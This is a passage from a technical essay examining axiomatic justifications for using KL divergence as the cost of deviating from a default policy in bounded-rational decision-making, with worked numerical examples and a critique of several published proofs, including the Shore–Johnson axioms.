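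In the running example, suppose an action x comes to mind with its default probability and the agent accepts it with probability exp(U(x) − 2). Let d be the event that the agent accepts the action. Then P(d) = 0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.378, and the policy after d is the tilt. The table shows the two parts of the cost, −log 0.378 ≈ 0.973.

| Action | π0 | P(d given action) | π | Per-action cost | log(π/π0) | Sum |
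|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.179 | 2 | −1.027 | 0.973 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.292 | 1 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.529 | 0 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Average under π | | | | 0.650 | 0.323 | 0.973 |
| Average under π0 | | | | 1.300 | −0.327 | 0.973 |

Ortega interprets the 0.650 as the expected cost of the individual choices, each treated as certain. The remaining 0.323 is the "entropy tax", which he considers an inevitable cost of changing one's choice probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe it as a penalty for not knowing which action will result, and conclude that an uncertain choice is more complex than the average of its parts.

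### Averaging under the new policy

That conclusion depends on the weights. The equation for P(d) holds for each action separately, so any set of weights that adds up to one gives a correct split. With the default probabilities as weights, the average per-action cost is 1.300, which is more than the total. The other term is then −KL(π0‖π), the negative of the divergence in the opposite direction. It subtracts 0.327 from the average, where the earlier term added 0.323, even though the agent and its deliberation are the same.

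Two reasons favor averaging under π. First, π describes what the agent does after thinking, so over many repetitions the average under π is the average over the actions the agent takes. Second, the chain rule weights the second stage of a choice by the chosen policy. Neither reason comes from the event axioms, which fix only the total of 0.973.

### Utilities in place of costs

So far the agent has not optimized anything. Once d is given, conditioning determines π. To get an objective, Ortega replaces the per-action costs with "arbitrary numbers" and lets the policy vary. Writing c(x) for these numbers and q for the policy under consideration, the expression becomes

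G(q) = Σ q(x)c(x) + (1/β) KL(q‖π0).

If we define utility as U(x) = C − c(x), where C is a constant, then minimizing G is the same as maximizing the free-energy objective. In the example, C is 2, so the certainty equivalent is 2 − 0.973 = 1.027.

G has a familiar use in statistics. If the actions are hypotheses and d is the data, then P(d|x) is the likelihood and π is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* explains how statisticians minimize an expression of this kind to find or approximate the posterior when they cannot easily compute it directly. The minimum of the expression is minus the log of the probability of the data. The paper points out that many other error measures would have the same minimum, so even in Bayesian inference the expression is one choice among several.

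The event axioms give G a meaning only at its minimum, q = π, where it equals the cost of d. At other policies, G does not measure the cost of reaching that policy. For example, G is 1.300 at the default policy, but an agent that stays at its default needs no deliberation and so has zero cost.

Per-action costs cannot be negative, but this is not a serious restriction. With finitely many actions, one can choose C at least as large as the highest utility and set P(d|x) = exp(β(U(x) − C)), so every utility function corresponds to some event. The difficulty is that a per-action cost measures how unlikely an action is to pass deliberation, while a utility measures how good the action is. For example, a chess sacrifice may come to mind at once and be the best move on the board, yet still take an hour to verify.

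It also affects the agent's net payoff. Suppose the utilities are sums of money and deliberation costs one unit of money per nat. An agent that reaches the tilt through d then receives 1.350 on average and pays the full 0.973, which leaves 0.377, less than the 0.700 it would have collected by following its default. The free-energy objective gives 1.027 because it subtracts only the KL part and treats the per-action part as the utility. Ortega and colleagues openly accept this identification because they want to reduce utility and choice probability to the single concept of decision complexity, but someone who thinks of utility as independent of effort has no reason to accept it.

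### The cheapest event that produces a policy

Many different events lead to the same policy. If the agent in the example accepted actions with probability exp(U(x) − 3), it would again end up with the tilt, but the cost would be 1.973, the sum of a per-action part of 1.650 and an unchanged KL part of 0.323. A natural definition of a policy's cost is therefore the lowest cost of any event that produces it.

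The probability that x and d both happen cannot exceed the probability of x alone, so π(x)P(d) ≤ π0(x) for every action. Hence P(d) is at most the smallest value of π0(x)/π(x), and the cost is at least

(1/β) log max π(x)/π0(x).

The agent can achieve this by always accepting the action whose probability rises by the largest factor and accepting the others in proportion to their own ratios. Ortega and colleagues find the same limit when they look for the most efficient way to sample from the new policy. Apart from the factor 1/β, this limit is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. For the tilt, the largest ratio is 0.529/0.2 ≈ 2.65, whose logarithm is 0.973, so the event d in the table has the lowest cost.

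Taken literally, the event axioms imply that a single decision costs the infinite-order Rényi divergence. KL is part of this cost and never exceeds it, because the per-action costs are not negative. The two are equal when d only rules out actions.

The KL divergence and the cost of the least costly event can also be very far apart. Suppose an agent chooses a certain action once in 10,000 occasions by default, and once in 100 after deliberating. The KL divergence is only about 0.036 nats, because the policy has barely changed on most occasions. The least costly event that produces the new policy costs log 100 ≈ 4.605 nats, because the agent has to reject the common action about 99 times out of 100 when it comes to mind to make the rare one a hundred times more likely. Ortega is right that the entropy tax is unavoidable, in the sense that no event producing the policy costs less, but here the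 tax is less than a hundredth of the lowest possible cost.

### Spreading the cost over many decisions

KL divergence becomes the whole cost if the agent makes the same decision many times and the cost is assessed on the whole batch. The reasoning is an old counting argument for maximum entropy, which *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* presents as a way of choosing beliefs. When many balls fall at random into buckets, the log of the number of ways to get a given set of frequencies, divided by the number of balls, approaches the entropy of those frequencies. If the buckets have unequal default probabilities, the log probability of the frequencies, divided by the number of balls, approaches minus their KL divergence from the default.

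Suppose the agent makes 1,000 independent decisions under its default policy, and let d be the event that it takes the three actions exactly 179, 292 and 529 times. Given d, each decision on its own follows the tilt to three decimal places. Under the event axioms, d costs about 329.7 nats, or 0.330 per decision. For 100 decisions with counts of 18, 29 and 53, the cost per decision is 0.369. As the number of decisions grows, the cost per decision approaches the KL divergence of 0.323, and no event that makes every decision follow the tilt can cost less than 0.323 nats per decision.

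This argument justifies KL from the cost of events without turning costs into utilities. It applies to an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly, cares only about how often it takes each action, and can treat the whole series as one act of deliberation. The antelope fleeing a predator doesn't meet these conditions. For a single decision, the conditioning argument lets us interpret KL as one component of the effort, but it gives no reason to use that component as the agent's cost instead of the total.

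Braun and Sebastian Gottwald later took a different approach in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. They start with an unspecified cost of moving from one distribution to another, and require only that the cost increase as the agent becomes less uncertain relative to its default. They acknowledge that many measures satisfy this requirement, so they add a condition on the policies themselves, the chain rule, to single out KL.

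## Costs that add up when a choice is made in stages

A diner can compare all the dishes on a menu at once, or she can first choose between fish and meat and then compare the dishes in that section. If her habits and her final probability of ordering each dish are the same either way, the chain rule requires the total cost to be the same too.

Let D(π‖π0) be the cost of moving from the default to the chosen policy, whatever its formula turns out to be. Sort the actions into groups. Let w0(g) and w(g) be the probabilities of group g under the two policies, and let π0_g and π_g be the policies within that group. The chain rule is then

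D(π‖π0) = D(w‖w0) + Σ w(g) D(π_g‖π0_g).

One reason to accept that costs add across stages is that the division into stages often comes from the analyst's description rather than the decision itself. An analyst can record "take the train to Leeds" as a single action, or as a choice of the train followed by a choice of Leeds, and the traveller's effort should be the same either way.

The weights need a separate justification. The rule averages the later costs under the chosen policy, on the reasoning that the diner compares fish dishes only when she has settled on fish. Averaging under the default policy would instead favour KL(π0‖π), which obeys the chain rule with the weights w0(g). So the case for KL(π‖π0) depends partly on the claim that an agent incurs the cost of a later choice only when it reaches that choice.

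In the running example, actions 2 and 3 can be treated as a group. The default policy gives the group a probability of 0.5 and, within it, gives actions 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The exponential tilt raises the group's probability to 0.821 and changes the probabilities within it to 0.356 and 0.644. The table compares the cost of the whole move with the cost in stages. Each entry is rounded separately.

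| Divergence | Direct | First stage | Second stage, times 0.821 | Total in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.323 | 0.223 | 0.100 | 0.323 |
| Chi-squared | 0.748 | 0.412 | 0.204 | 0.617 |
| Total variation | 0.329 | 0.321 | 0.201 | 0.522 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.973 | 0.496 | 0.392 | 0.887 |

Only KL gives the same total whether the agent decides all at once or in stages. Here, deciding in stages would lower the total under a chi-squared cost and raise it under a total variation cost.

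### From four conditions to KL

The theorem in *Entropy and Diversity* that singles out KL first appeared, with a short proof, in *A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017). Besides the chain rule, it requires only that D be measurable in the default policy, unchanged when actions are relabeled, and zero for identical policies. Chi-squared also meets those three conditions, so it is mainly the chain rule that singles out KL.

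The proof starts with L(a), the cost of always taking one of two actions when that action has default probability a. Suppose a policy keeps some actions, whose total default probability is R, and never takes the others. If the kept actions form one group and the discarded actions form another, the discarded group has weight zero in the chain rule, so the total cost is L(R) plus the cost of any change within the kept group.

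Next, take three actions with default probabilities αβ, α(1−β) and 1−α, and an agent that always takes the first. Choosing it directly costs L(αβ). The agent could also rule out the third action, at a cost of L(α), and then choose the first over the second. Its default probability is by then β, so this costs L(β). The two routes must cost the same:

L(αβ) = L(α) + L(β).

This is Cauchy's functional equation again, in its multiplicative form. Measurability rules out the pathological solutions, as monotonicity did for the event axioms, so L(a) = −c log a for some constant c.

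So far the argument gives only the logarithmic cost of an event. It does not yet cover policies like the tilt, which keep every action but change the probabilities by unequal factors. Leinster extends it to these policies by computing the cost of a single move in two ways, a step he adapts from the mathematicians Baez and Fritz.

Suppose π gives every action a positive probability. Pick a number α small enough that απ(x) ≤ π0(x) for every action x. Split each action into an "accepted" version with default probability απ(x) and a "rejected" version with the remainder, π0(x) − απ(x). The agent takes the accepted version of x with probability π(x) and never takes a rejected version.

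Ruling out the rejected versions first has a cost of L(α), because the accepted versions have a total default probability of α. Among the accepted versions, the default policy is already π, so there is no further cost. The total cost is −c log α.

The agent could instead choose the action first, at a cost of D(π‖π0), and then choose its accepted version. Within action x, that version has default probability απ(x)/π0(x), so choosing it costs −c log(απ(x)/π0(x)). The average of this under π is −c log α − c KL(π‖π0). Setting the two totals equal gives

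D(π‖π0) − c log α − c KL(π‖π0) = −c log α,

and therefore D(π‖π0) = c KL(π‖π0). If π omits some actions, the agent rules them out first and the same argument applies to the rest. A cost of deviating needs a positive c, which is 1/β.

For the tilt with α = 0.378, the accepted versions reproduce the deliberation event from the conditioning argument, and the two routes give the same split of 0.973 nats into 0.650 and 0.323. The chain rule justifies treating the 0.323 as the agent's cost, which the event axioms did not, and it also supplies the weights.

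The theorem assumes more than the event axioms do, because it requires every move between two policies to have its own cost, whether or not the agent makes that move by conditioning on an event. Taken literally, the event axioms lead instead to the infinite-order Rényi divergence, which violates the chain rule in the table above. The two sets of axioms therefore agree on the cost of deterministic choices but can disagree on the cost of other choices.

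The theorem fails without the condition that identical policies have zero cost. Leinster points out that the cross-entropy, Σ π(x) log(1/π0(x)), satisfies the other three conditions. In the example, it would assign a cost of 1.030 nats to following the default policy. Cross-entropy is also linear in π, so at β = 1 an agent that subtracted it from expected utility would always take the action with the highest value of U + log π0, here action 3, instead of randomizing.

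### What the other proofs assume

Hobson gave one of the first characterizations of KL divergence for ordinary probability distributions in 1969. Rényi had proved a theorem in 1961. *Entropy and Diversity* explains that it relied on "generalized" distributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than one, and does not translate easily to ordinary ones. Kannappan and Ng followed in 1973 with a result close to Leinster's, but they never stated it explicitly. Csiszár stated it in 2008 and credited them.

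All three theorems in the table assume that labels do not matter. They differ in the remaining hypotheses.

| Theorem | Regularity | Zero cost required for | Form of the chain rule | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobson | Continuous in both policies | Any two identical policies | Two groups of any size | Monotonicity |
| Kannappan and Ng | Measurable in each policy separately | Two equally likely actions only | One group of two actions, the rest single | None |
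| Leinster | Measurable in the default | Any two identical policies | Any number of groups | None |

The different forms of the chain rule are equivalent if the cost doesn't depend on how the actions are labeled, since each form then implies the others by induction. So anyone who accepts the rule for grouping a single pair of actions, as in the running example, must also accept it for every tree of decisions.

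Hobson's monotonicity condition requires that narrowing N equally likely options down to M cost more when M is smaller or N is larger. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, derive the part about N from the chain rule. An agent can narrow N options to M in two steps, stopping at some number in between. The costs of the two steps add and neither is negative, so starting from more options cannot cost less. They get the part about M from their definition of a cost, which requires it to rise as uncertainty relative to the default falls.

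Baez and Fritz use category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. They assign a quantity to each measurement paired with a hypothesis about the state that produced its result. They require this quantity to add up when one measurement follows another, average over mixtures, be zero when the hypothesis is exactly right, and satisfy a weak form of continuity. The first requirement takes the place of the chain rule used in other derivations.

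These refinements matter more to mathematicians than to anyone deciding whether an agent's cost should be KL. Few people would defend a cost that is not measurable. Every proof relies on the chain rule or something equivalent, and weakening the other hypotheses does not make the chain rule more plausible.

The same condition supports the cost that Mattsson and Weibull attach to avoiding mistakes. According to Gottwald and Braun, Mattsson and Weibull build on Hobson's theorem in their published 2002 article. They require the effort of control to be monotonic for equally likely options and invariant when the decision is broken into parts, which is the chain rule. Their model normalizes the achieved utility for the number of alternatives, so with a uniform default, ten equally good options have the same certainty equivalent as one. In the usual logit model, where random noise affects the utility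 of each option, ten copies of an option are worth (log 10)/β more than one, because the person gets ten chances at a favourable draw.

Whether the effort of avoiding mistakes is invariant in this way depends on the task. A pianist reaching for a key makes one movement, even if we describe it as choosing an octave and then a note, so the axiom seems reasonable. But someone who opens a menu on a screen and then clicks on an item makes two movements, each with its own chance of a slip. There is no obvious reason why these should take the same total effort as one click on a longer list.

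### Can splitting a decision only save effort?

Gottwald and Braun make the stronger claim that, for every f-divergence with a strictly convex and differentiable f, a decision costs at least as much when made directly as when made in stages. An agent with such a cost could then save effort by splitting its decision, for example through a more intelligent search strategy. KL is the same either way, and might be the minimal processing cost that no strategy can remove.

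The chi-squared row of the table fits this claim, and so does their illustration, in which an agent picks one of 2^k equally likely options by repeated halving. With eight options, the chi-squared cost is 7 for choosing directly and 1 for each halving, so three halvings cost 3. These totals happen to match the number of comparisons needed to search eight items, which can be seven if the list is unsorted and is three if it is sorted and searched by halving. The KL cost is 3 bits whether the agent chooses directly or by halving.

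But the claim is false. Take two groups that each have default probability 0.5. The first contains 11 equally likely options and the second contains only one. The agent lowers the first group's probability to 0.1, and whenever it does enter that group, it always takes the same option. Directly, chi-squared gives

0.1²/(0.5/11) + 0.9²/0.5 − 1 = 0.84.

When the agent chooses in stages, choosing the group has a chi-squared cost of 0.1²/0.5 + 0.9²/0.5 − 1 = 0.64. Narrowing 11 options to one costs 10, but the agent does this a tenth of the time, so it adds 1 on average. The total is 1.64, nearly twice the cost of choosing directly. The KL cost is 0.608 whether the agent chooses in stages or directly.

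Chi-squared fails the chain rule because it weights the second-stage costs differently. The direct chi-squared cost equals the first-stage cost plus a sum of the second-stage costs weighted by w²/w0, whereas the chain rule weights them by w. The chi-squared weights are larger than w for groups that the agent has made more probable and smaller for groups that it has made less probable. In the running example, the probability of the group containing actions 2 and 3 rose from 0.5 to 0.821, so its weight is 1.348 and choosing directly costs more than choosing in stages. In the counterexample, the first group's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so its weight is only 0.02. Choosing in stages costs more under chi-squared when the agent departs far from the default within a group that it mostly avoids.

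KL is also not the minimum cost when the unit is the cost of halving the options once, as in Gottwald and Braun's illustration. Under the Tsallis relative entropy of order 1/2, picking one of eight options costs 1.293 directly, while each halving costs 0.586, or 1.757 for all three. The direct choice therefore costs 2.21 units, compared with 3 under KL.

The error is in the appendix, where the proof starts with costs of the form Σ f(π(x)) and replaces f(t) with f(t) − k(t − 1), choosing k so that the new function has zero slope at t = 1. This changes the cost by k(n − 1), because the terms π(x) − 1 add up to 1 − n over n actions, although Gottwald and Braun say that the cost is unchanged. The zero slope is therefore an additional assumption. The same replacement would leave an f-divergence unchanged, since the average of π/π0 − 1 under the default is zero. But the proof reaches f-divergences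 by cutting the actions into m equally likely pieces, which turns f(t) into f(mt)/m. The slope of that function at 1 is f′(m), which is positive when f′(1) = 0 and m is greater than 1, so the earlier result does not apply.

No better proof could save the claim, because among differentiable f-divergences it holds only for KL. Take a group with default probability w0, and let the first stage multiply this by x. Within the group, let Y be the ratio of each action's chosen probability to its default probability, and write E for the average under the default policy there, so that E[Y] = 1. If the agent changes nothing inside the other groups, the direct cost minus the staged cost is

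w0 · (E[f(xY)] − f(x) − x E[f(Y)]).

At x = 1 this is zero, since the first stage does nothing. If the difference could never be negative, x = 1 would be a minimum and the derivative there would have to vanish:

E[Y f′(Y) − f(Y)] = f′(1), for every Y with average 1.

That is possible only if t f′(t) − f(t) is a straight line in t. Solving for f with f(1) = 0 gives f(t) = c t log t + b(t − 1), and the term in b adds nothing to the divergence. For every other differentiable f, the derivative is nonzero for some Y, and the difference changes sign as x passes through 1. Staging then lowers the total cost of some decisions and raises it for others.

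KL is thus the neutral case, not the lowest one. The same appendix also shows that a continuous cost obeying the chain rule must be a multiple of KL, and that result is unaffected because its proof does not use the mistaken claim. But the suggestion that KL is a component of every reasonable cost of deciding must be dropped. It would have given even people who doubt the chain rule a reason to use KL.

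### Decisions whose stages do not add up

Time is the easiest decision cost to measure, and Rommeswinkel (2025), in *Procedural Mixture Sets*, examines how decision times could combine across stages. In his illustrative example, a traveller chooses the plane, bus or car with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The choice takes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds plus one second of deliberation for each bit of entropy in the probabilities, about 1.87 seconds in all. If the traveller first decides whether to fly, that stage takes 0.722 seconds of deliberation. Deciding between bus and car takes another 0.811 seconds, but the traveller needs this stage only four times in five. The average deliberation time is therefore 0.722 + 0.8 × 0.811 = 1.371 seconds, the same as for the direct choice.

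Reaction time may not add up across stages the way deliberation does. Rommeswinkel's formula counts reaction time once, however the choice is divided. If the traveller had to react afresh at the second stage, staging would add 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 seconds. Any fixed cost per stage has this effect, such as the time to switch attention or the trouble of calling another meeting. A person with such costs has a reason to merge stages, but under the chain rule merging them would not change the total cost.

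These figures also raise a more awkward problem for KL. In Rommeswinkel's example, an even choice between two options takes 1.5 seconds, even when the options are identical buses. This is longer than any other choice between two, and he cites experimental work that finds the same pattern. Yet with a uniform default, an even choice has a KL cost of zero. Entropy and KL both satisfy a chain rule, but with a uniform default KL falls as entropy rises. So evidence that decision times add up across stages would not be evidence that KL measures the time taken. A defender of KL can answer that time is the wrong resource, or that people spend time on close calls that a well-adjusted agent would leave to habit. With either answer, the defender gives up the most obvious way of testing the cost. Rommeswinkel also doesn't assume that times add up. He requires only that a longer sub-decision make the whole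 decision longer, which allows Tsallis entropies as well as Shannon's.

The chain rule can understate the cost when the two stages share computation. To choose well between action 1 and the group of actions 2 and 3, the agent in the running example needs to know the group's value. At β = 1 the group's certainty equivalent is log(0.6e + 0.4e²) ≈ 1.523, which depends on the utilities of both actions in the group, so the agent must evaluate both even if it then takes action 1. The chain rule counts the second-stage cost only when the agent chooses the group, which happens 82.1% of the time, and gives a total of 0.323 nats. If the agent prepares its second-stage policy in advance every time, the total is 0.223 + 0.121, or about 0.34 nats.

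The gap is small here because the agent usually enters the group. It would be much larger for a chess player who studies replies to a dozen openings and faces only two of them. But the chain rule suits an agent that can put off all work on a group until it enters the group, perhaps because earlier experience has taught it roughly what the group is worth.

Some models are designed to break the rule. In the nested logit, which Pitis discusses as a remedy for choices among similar actions, the modeller sorts the actions into "nests". One version describes an agent whose cost of deviating depends on the stage. For example, if β is 1 between nests and 2 within them, deviating costs less within a nest than between nests. With the same utilities and default policy, the three-action agent then takes action 3 with probability 0.696 if actions 2 and 3 share a nest, but 0.501 if actions 1 and 2 do.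 If β were 1 at both stages, the agent would follow the exponential tilt under either grouping and take action 3 with probability 0.529.

This dependence is a fault if an analyst chose the groups for convenience, because the policy then changes with something unrelated to the agent. But if the agent finds two bus routes easier to compare with each other than with a flight, the groups reflect how the agent compares options, and a cost that ignores them is incomplete.

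A single divergence also cannot easily represent the costs of an agent that uses several resources at once. Deciding in stages may take longer but save memory, because the agent considers fewer options at a time. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that a cost that depends only on the initial and final policies ignores how the agent moved between them, and cannot weigh time against memory or power without further assumptions about the process. They offer such costs as a baseline against which to compare real mechanisms. An agent indifferent to staging is a sensible reference point for that purpose, even if few actual decision-makers are indifferent to it.

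## Invariance, separate problems and the Shore–Johnson dispute

Someone who doubts the chain rule can still try to derive KL from conditions that do not mention stages. One possible condition is that the cost stays the same when only the description of the actions changes. Another is that an agent with two unrelated choices ends up with the same policy whether it considers them separately or together.

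### Redescribing the actions

Suppose action 3 in the running example is "take the bus", and an analyst starts recording which of two identical buses the agent boards. The default probability of 0.2 becomes 0.1 for each bus, and the exponential tilt's probability of 0.529 becomes about 0.265 for each. The ratio of chosen to default probability is still 2.65. In an f-divergence, one term of 0.2·f(2.65) becomes two terms of 0.1·f(2.65), so the total does not change. A Rényi divergence is a function of such a total, so it does not change either. Relabelling the actions only reorders the terms.

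The same holds when the actions form a continuum and the analyst changes the scale. Jizba and Korbel (2019) point out in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* that a Rényi divergence depends on the two distributions only through the ratio of their densities. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

An entropy bonus with no default policy in the formula passes the relabelling test but fails the other two. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, an agent that maximizes expected utility plus entropy takes action 3 with probability 0.665. If the analyst lists the two buses that make up action 3 separately, the probability of taking one or the other rises to 0.799. The agent's behavior also depends on the scale used to measure its actions. Suppose a driver has to cover 100 km in between one and two hours and does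 not care how long the trip takes. If the bonus is the entropy of her speed, she chooses uniformly between 50 and 100 km/h, and the trip takes more than an hour and a half with probability 1/3. If the bonus is the entropy of her travel time, that probability is 1/2.

The entropy bonus is a KL penalty with an unstated default, uniform over whatever list or scale the analyst used. Invariance is therefore a good reason to state the default. It doesn't favor KL, since all f-divergences and Rényi divergences are invariant. Duplicate actions cause a separate problem for the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

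The data-processing inequality is a stronger demand, because it covers every noisy or coarsening map, but it does not narrow the choice of cost much further. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, show that with three or more actions, a cost that is a sum of one term per action obeys the inequality only if it is an f-divergence. They also noticed that earlier proofs had overlooked the case of two actions, where the claim is false. For example, if p and q are the chosen and default probabilities of one of the two actions, then 4(p − q)² obeys the inequality but is not an f-divergence.

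### Defaults that act like utilities

To get from the f-divergences to KL, we need another condition. One candidate comes from geometry. Take a convex function G of the policy and draw the plane that touches its graph at π0. The Bregman divergence from π0 to π is the height of the graph above that plane at π:

G(π) − G(π0) − Σ G_a(π0)·(π(a) − π0(a)),

where G_a is the slope of G in the direction of action a. If G is Σ π² the result is the squared distance Σ (π − π0)², and if G is Σ π log π the result is KL.

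The chosen policy π enters the Bregman formula only through G(π) and a weighted sum of its probabilities. Expected utility is also a weighted sum of these probabilities, so an agent with a Bregman penalty behaves as if it had no default and instead received an extra utility of G_a(π0)/β for each action a. Under KL, this extra utility is (1/β) log π0(a), up to a constant, which is the conjugate utility that Ortega and Braun added to the target. The chi-squared penalty can't be translated this way because it contains π²/π0, so changing the default changes how steeply the penalty rises.

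Squared distance fails the splitting test. Raising one action's probability by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the total, but if the action is split into two copies and each copy's probability rises by 0.1, the two together add only 0.02.

Jiao and colleagues prove that, for any number of actions, KL is the only divergence, up to a constant factor, that is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence. The proof is short for a smooth f and at least three actions. The second derivative of π0·f(π/π0) with respect to π is f″(π/π0)/π0, which cannot depend on π0 in a Bregman divergence. This derivative equals t·f″(t)/π, where t = π/π0. For a fixed π, it is independent of π0 only if t·f″(t) is constant, which makes f(t) a multiple of t log t plus a term that adds nothing to the divergence.

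Their harder theorem drops the assumption that the cost is a sum over actions. With three or more actions, a Bregman divergence must be a multiple of KL if it never changes when actions whose probabilities the agent has scaled by the same factor are merged. With two actions there are many exceptions, including 2(p − q)², because merging them leaves only one action.

Someone who thinks of habit as a liking for the familiar might accept a Bregman cost, because habit would then work like a bonus added to utility. But habit can also be stiffness. A pianist who has always used one fingering may not like it any better than another, but may find each further departure from it harder than the last. I don't see why this effort should have the Bregman form, and most people who use Bregman divergences choose them because they are convenient in optimization.

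Economics has a similar theorem about the cost of learning. In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) study agents who acquire information at a cost before acting. The cost is the expected value of a convex function of their updated beliefs minus its value at their initial beliefs, which is an average Bregman divergence from initial to updated beliefs. They add one axiom, "invariance under compression", under which choices do not change when states of the world with identical payoffs are merged into one. Only the cost based on Shannon entropy, an average KL divergence, satisfies this axiom. They present the Shannon cost as an ideal and cite experiments in which people depart from it, for example because some states are harder to tell apart than others.

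### Two unrelated choices

The other route uses unrelated choices. Suppose an agent makes two binary choices, each between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. The utilities add, the default is uniform over the four combinations, and β = 1. The table compares the results when the agent faces one choice alone and when it optimizes over both together.

| Penalty | Better option, one choice alone | Better option in each choice, both together | Both better options | Both better options, if independent |
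|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.534 |
| Chi-squared | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.391 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.396 | 0.418 |

Under KL, the second choice makes no difference. The weights exp(βU) multiply when utilities add, so the joint policy is the product of the separate ones.

Under chi-squared, the agent makes the better choice in each problem 62.5% of the time, as it would if it faced that problem alone, but the two choices become linked. It makes both better choices with probability 0.375, only the first with probability 0.25, only the second with probability 0.25, and neither with probability 0.125. If the agent has made the better first choice, it makes the better second choice 60% of the time, and otherwise 66.7% of the time. Chi-squared heavily penalizes large ratios between the agent's probabilities and the default ones, and independent choices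 would multiply the default probability of the best pair by 1.56. Linking the choices reduces this factor to 1.5, which lowers the penalty from 0.129 to 0.125 without any loss of expected utility. Under the Rényi penalty, even the probability of a single choice changes when the other problem is added.

KL is the only differentiable f-divergence that always passes this test. At an optimum with no zero probabilities, f′(π/π0) equals βU plus a constant. When the utilities of two choices add, the values of f′ must therefore add too, up to a constant. If the policy keeps the choices independent, the ratios π/π0 multiply. This means f′ must turn products into sums, so it is a logarithm.

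*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* contains a theorem that puts the condition on the cost instead of on the policy. If two choices are independent under the default policy, the cost of a joint policy must be at least the cost of changing the first choice plus the cost of changing the second, with equality only if the choices are also independent under the chosen policy. This condition is called superadditivity. A cost that satisfies it, is continuous, obeys the data-processing inequality and meets a few basic conditions (such as being zero for staying at the default) must be a multiple of KL.

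The proof compares the costs of repeated moves. If one move has a larger KL divergence than another, some noisy map turns a long series of repetitions of the first into a close approximation of the same number of repetitions of the second, while turning the first move's default exactly into the second's. By the data-processing inequality, the second series then cannot have a higher cost than the first, apart from the approximation error, and superadditivity keeps that error from affecting the result. Making the same comparison for every ratio of repetitions, such as three of one move to seven of another, determines all costs relative to a single reference move.

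Superadditivity rules out the Rényi divergences, which satisfy the data-processing inequality and are additive over independent choices. At order 2, the linked policy in the chi-squared row has a divergence of 0.118, less than the 0.121 for making the two changes separately. With KL, linking choices that are independent under the default policy never gives a lower divergence than making the same changes separately.

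People sometimes save effort by linking separate choices. Someone who wants to exercise more and cook more may find it easier to do both on the same days, because they only have to resolve once. The axiom is reasonable for an agent that must make a separate effort for each choice, but hard to defend for one that can set a general intention.

### The Shore–Johnson axioms

The best-known argument from separate problems is about inference rules. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson considered rules that take a prior and a set of required averages and return a distribution. They first stated how such a rule should behave, then asked what it minimizes. We can read the prior as the default policy, the required averages as targets for expected utility, and the returned distribution as the chosen policy.

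| Axiom | For a decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness | A default and a set of targets determine one policy. |
| Invariance | Renaming or rescaling the actions changes nothing else. |
| Subset independence | A target that concerns only the fish dishes does not change how the diner divides her choices among the meat dishes, given that she orders meat. |
| System independence | An agent with one target for lunch and another for its route home can plan them separately or together. |
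| No information | Without any target, the agent stays at the default. |

Shore and Johnson left the last condition implicit in their original list. Much of the later literature covers only uniform priors, so it is framed in terms of maximizing Shannon entropy.

For a uniform prior, the first three axioms already require the rule to optimize a sum Σ g(π(a)), with the same function g for every action, or an increasing function of such a sum. Jizba and Korbel (2018) go through the proof in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*.

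System independence then has to determine g. When each of two choices has its own target, g′ of each pair's probability is, at the optimum, the sum of a term for the first choice and a term for the second. Shore and Johnson took the axiom to mean that the joint distribution is the product of the two separate ones. Then g′ turns products into sums, as f′ did above, so g′ is a logarithm and the rule minimizes KL.

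### Uffink's objection

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink challenged this last step in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997), which asks whether consistency really singles out maximum entropy. His objection, as Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023) explain in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, is that the axiom is about independent systems, but Shore and Johnson applied it to any two systems about which we have separate pieces of information. If we know only the average height and average income of the people in a town, we don't know whether tall people earn more, so we can't conclude that height and income are unrelated.

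Without the product assumption, Uffink found that a whole family of rules meets the axioms. For some fixed q > 0, each one maximizes

(Σ π(a)^q)^(1/(1−q)),

or any increasing function of it. The limit at q = 1 gives Shannon entropy. With a uniform default, the rule for a given q picks the policy with the smallest Rényi divergence of order q, which is also the policy with the smallest Tsallis relative entropy of that order.

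If we already know that the systems are independent, these rules give the same answer whether we plan for the systems together or separately. This holds for every q because we consider only joint distributions of the form u(i)·v(j). The sum of their qth powers is Σ u^q times Σ v^q, so we can optimize each factor by itself.

### The dispute since 2013

Physicists took up the question because some of them were using entropies other than Shannon's to describe systems with strong correlations. In 2013 Steve Pressé and colleagues argued that these entropies introduce biases that the data do not support. Their case is strongest in a small example where all we know about two coins is that each lands heads 62.5% of the time. The rule with q = 2 gives a 37.5% probability that both land heads, instead of the 39.1% that would hold if the coins were independent. It therefore implies a negative correlation,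 even though we have no data on how the coins land together.

Constantino Tsallis, who proposed one of the entropies, replied in 2015 that the product rule was the wrong requirement for strongly correlated systems, and Pressé and colleagues defended the rule the same year. In 2019 Thomas Oikonomou and Baris Bagci argued that Rényi entropy violates the axioms. In a comment on that paper, Jizba and Korbel showed that the argument about system independence again assumed a product distribution at the start.

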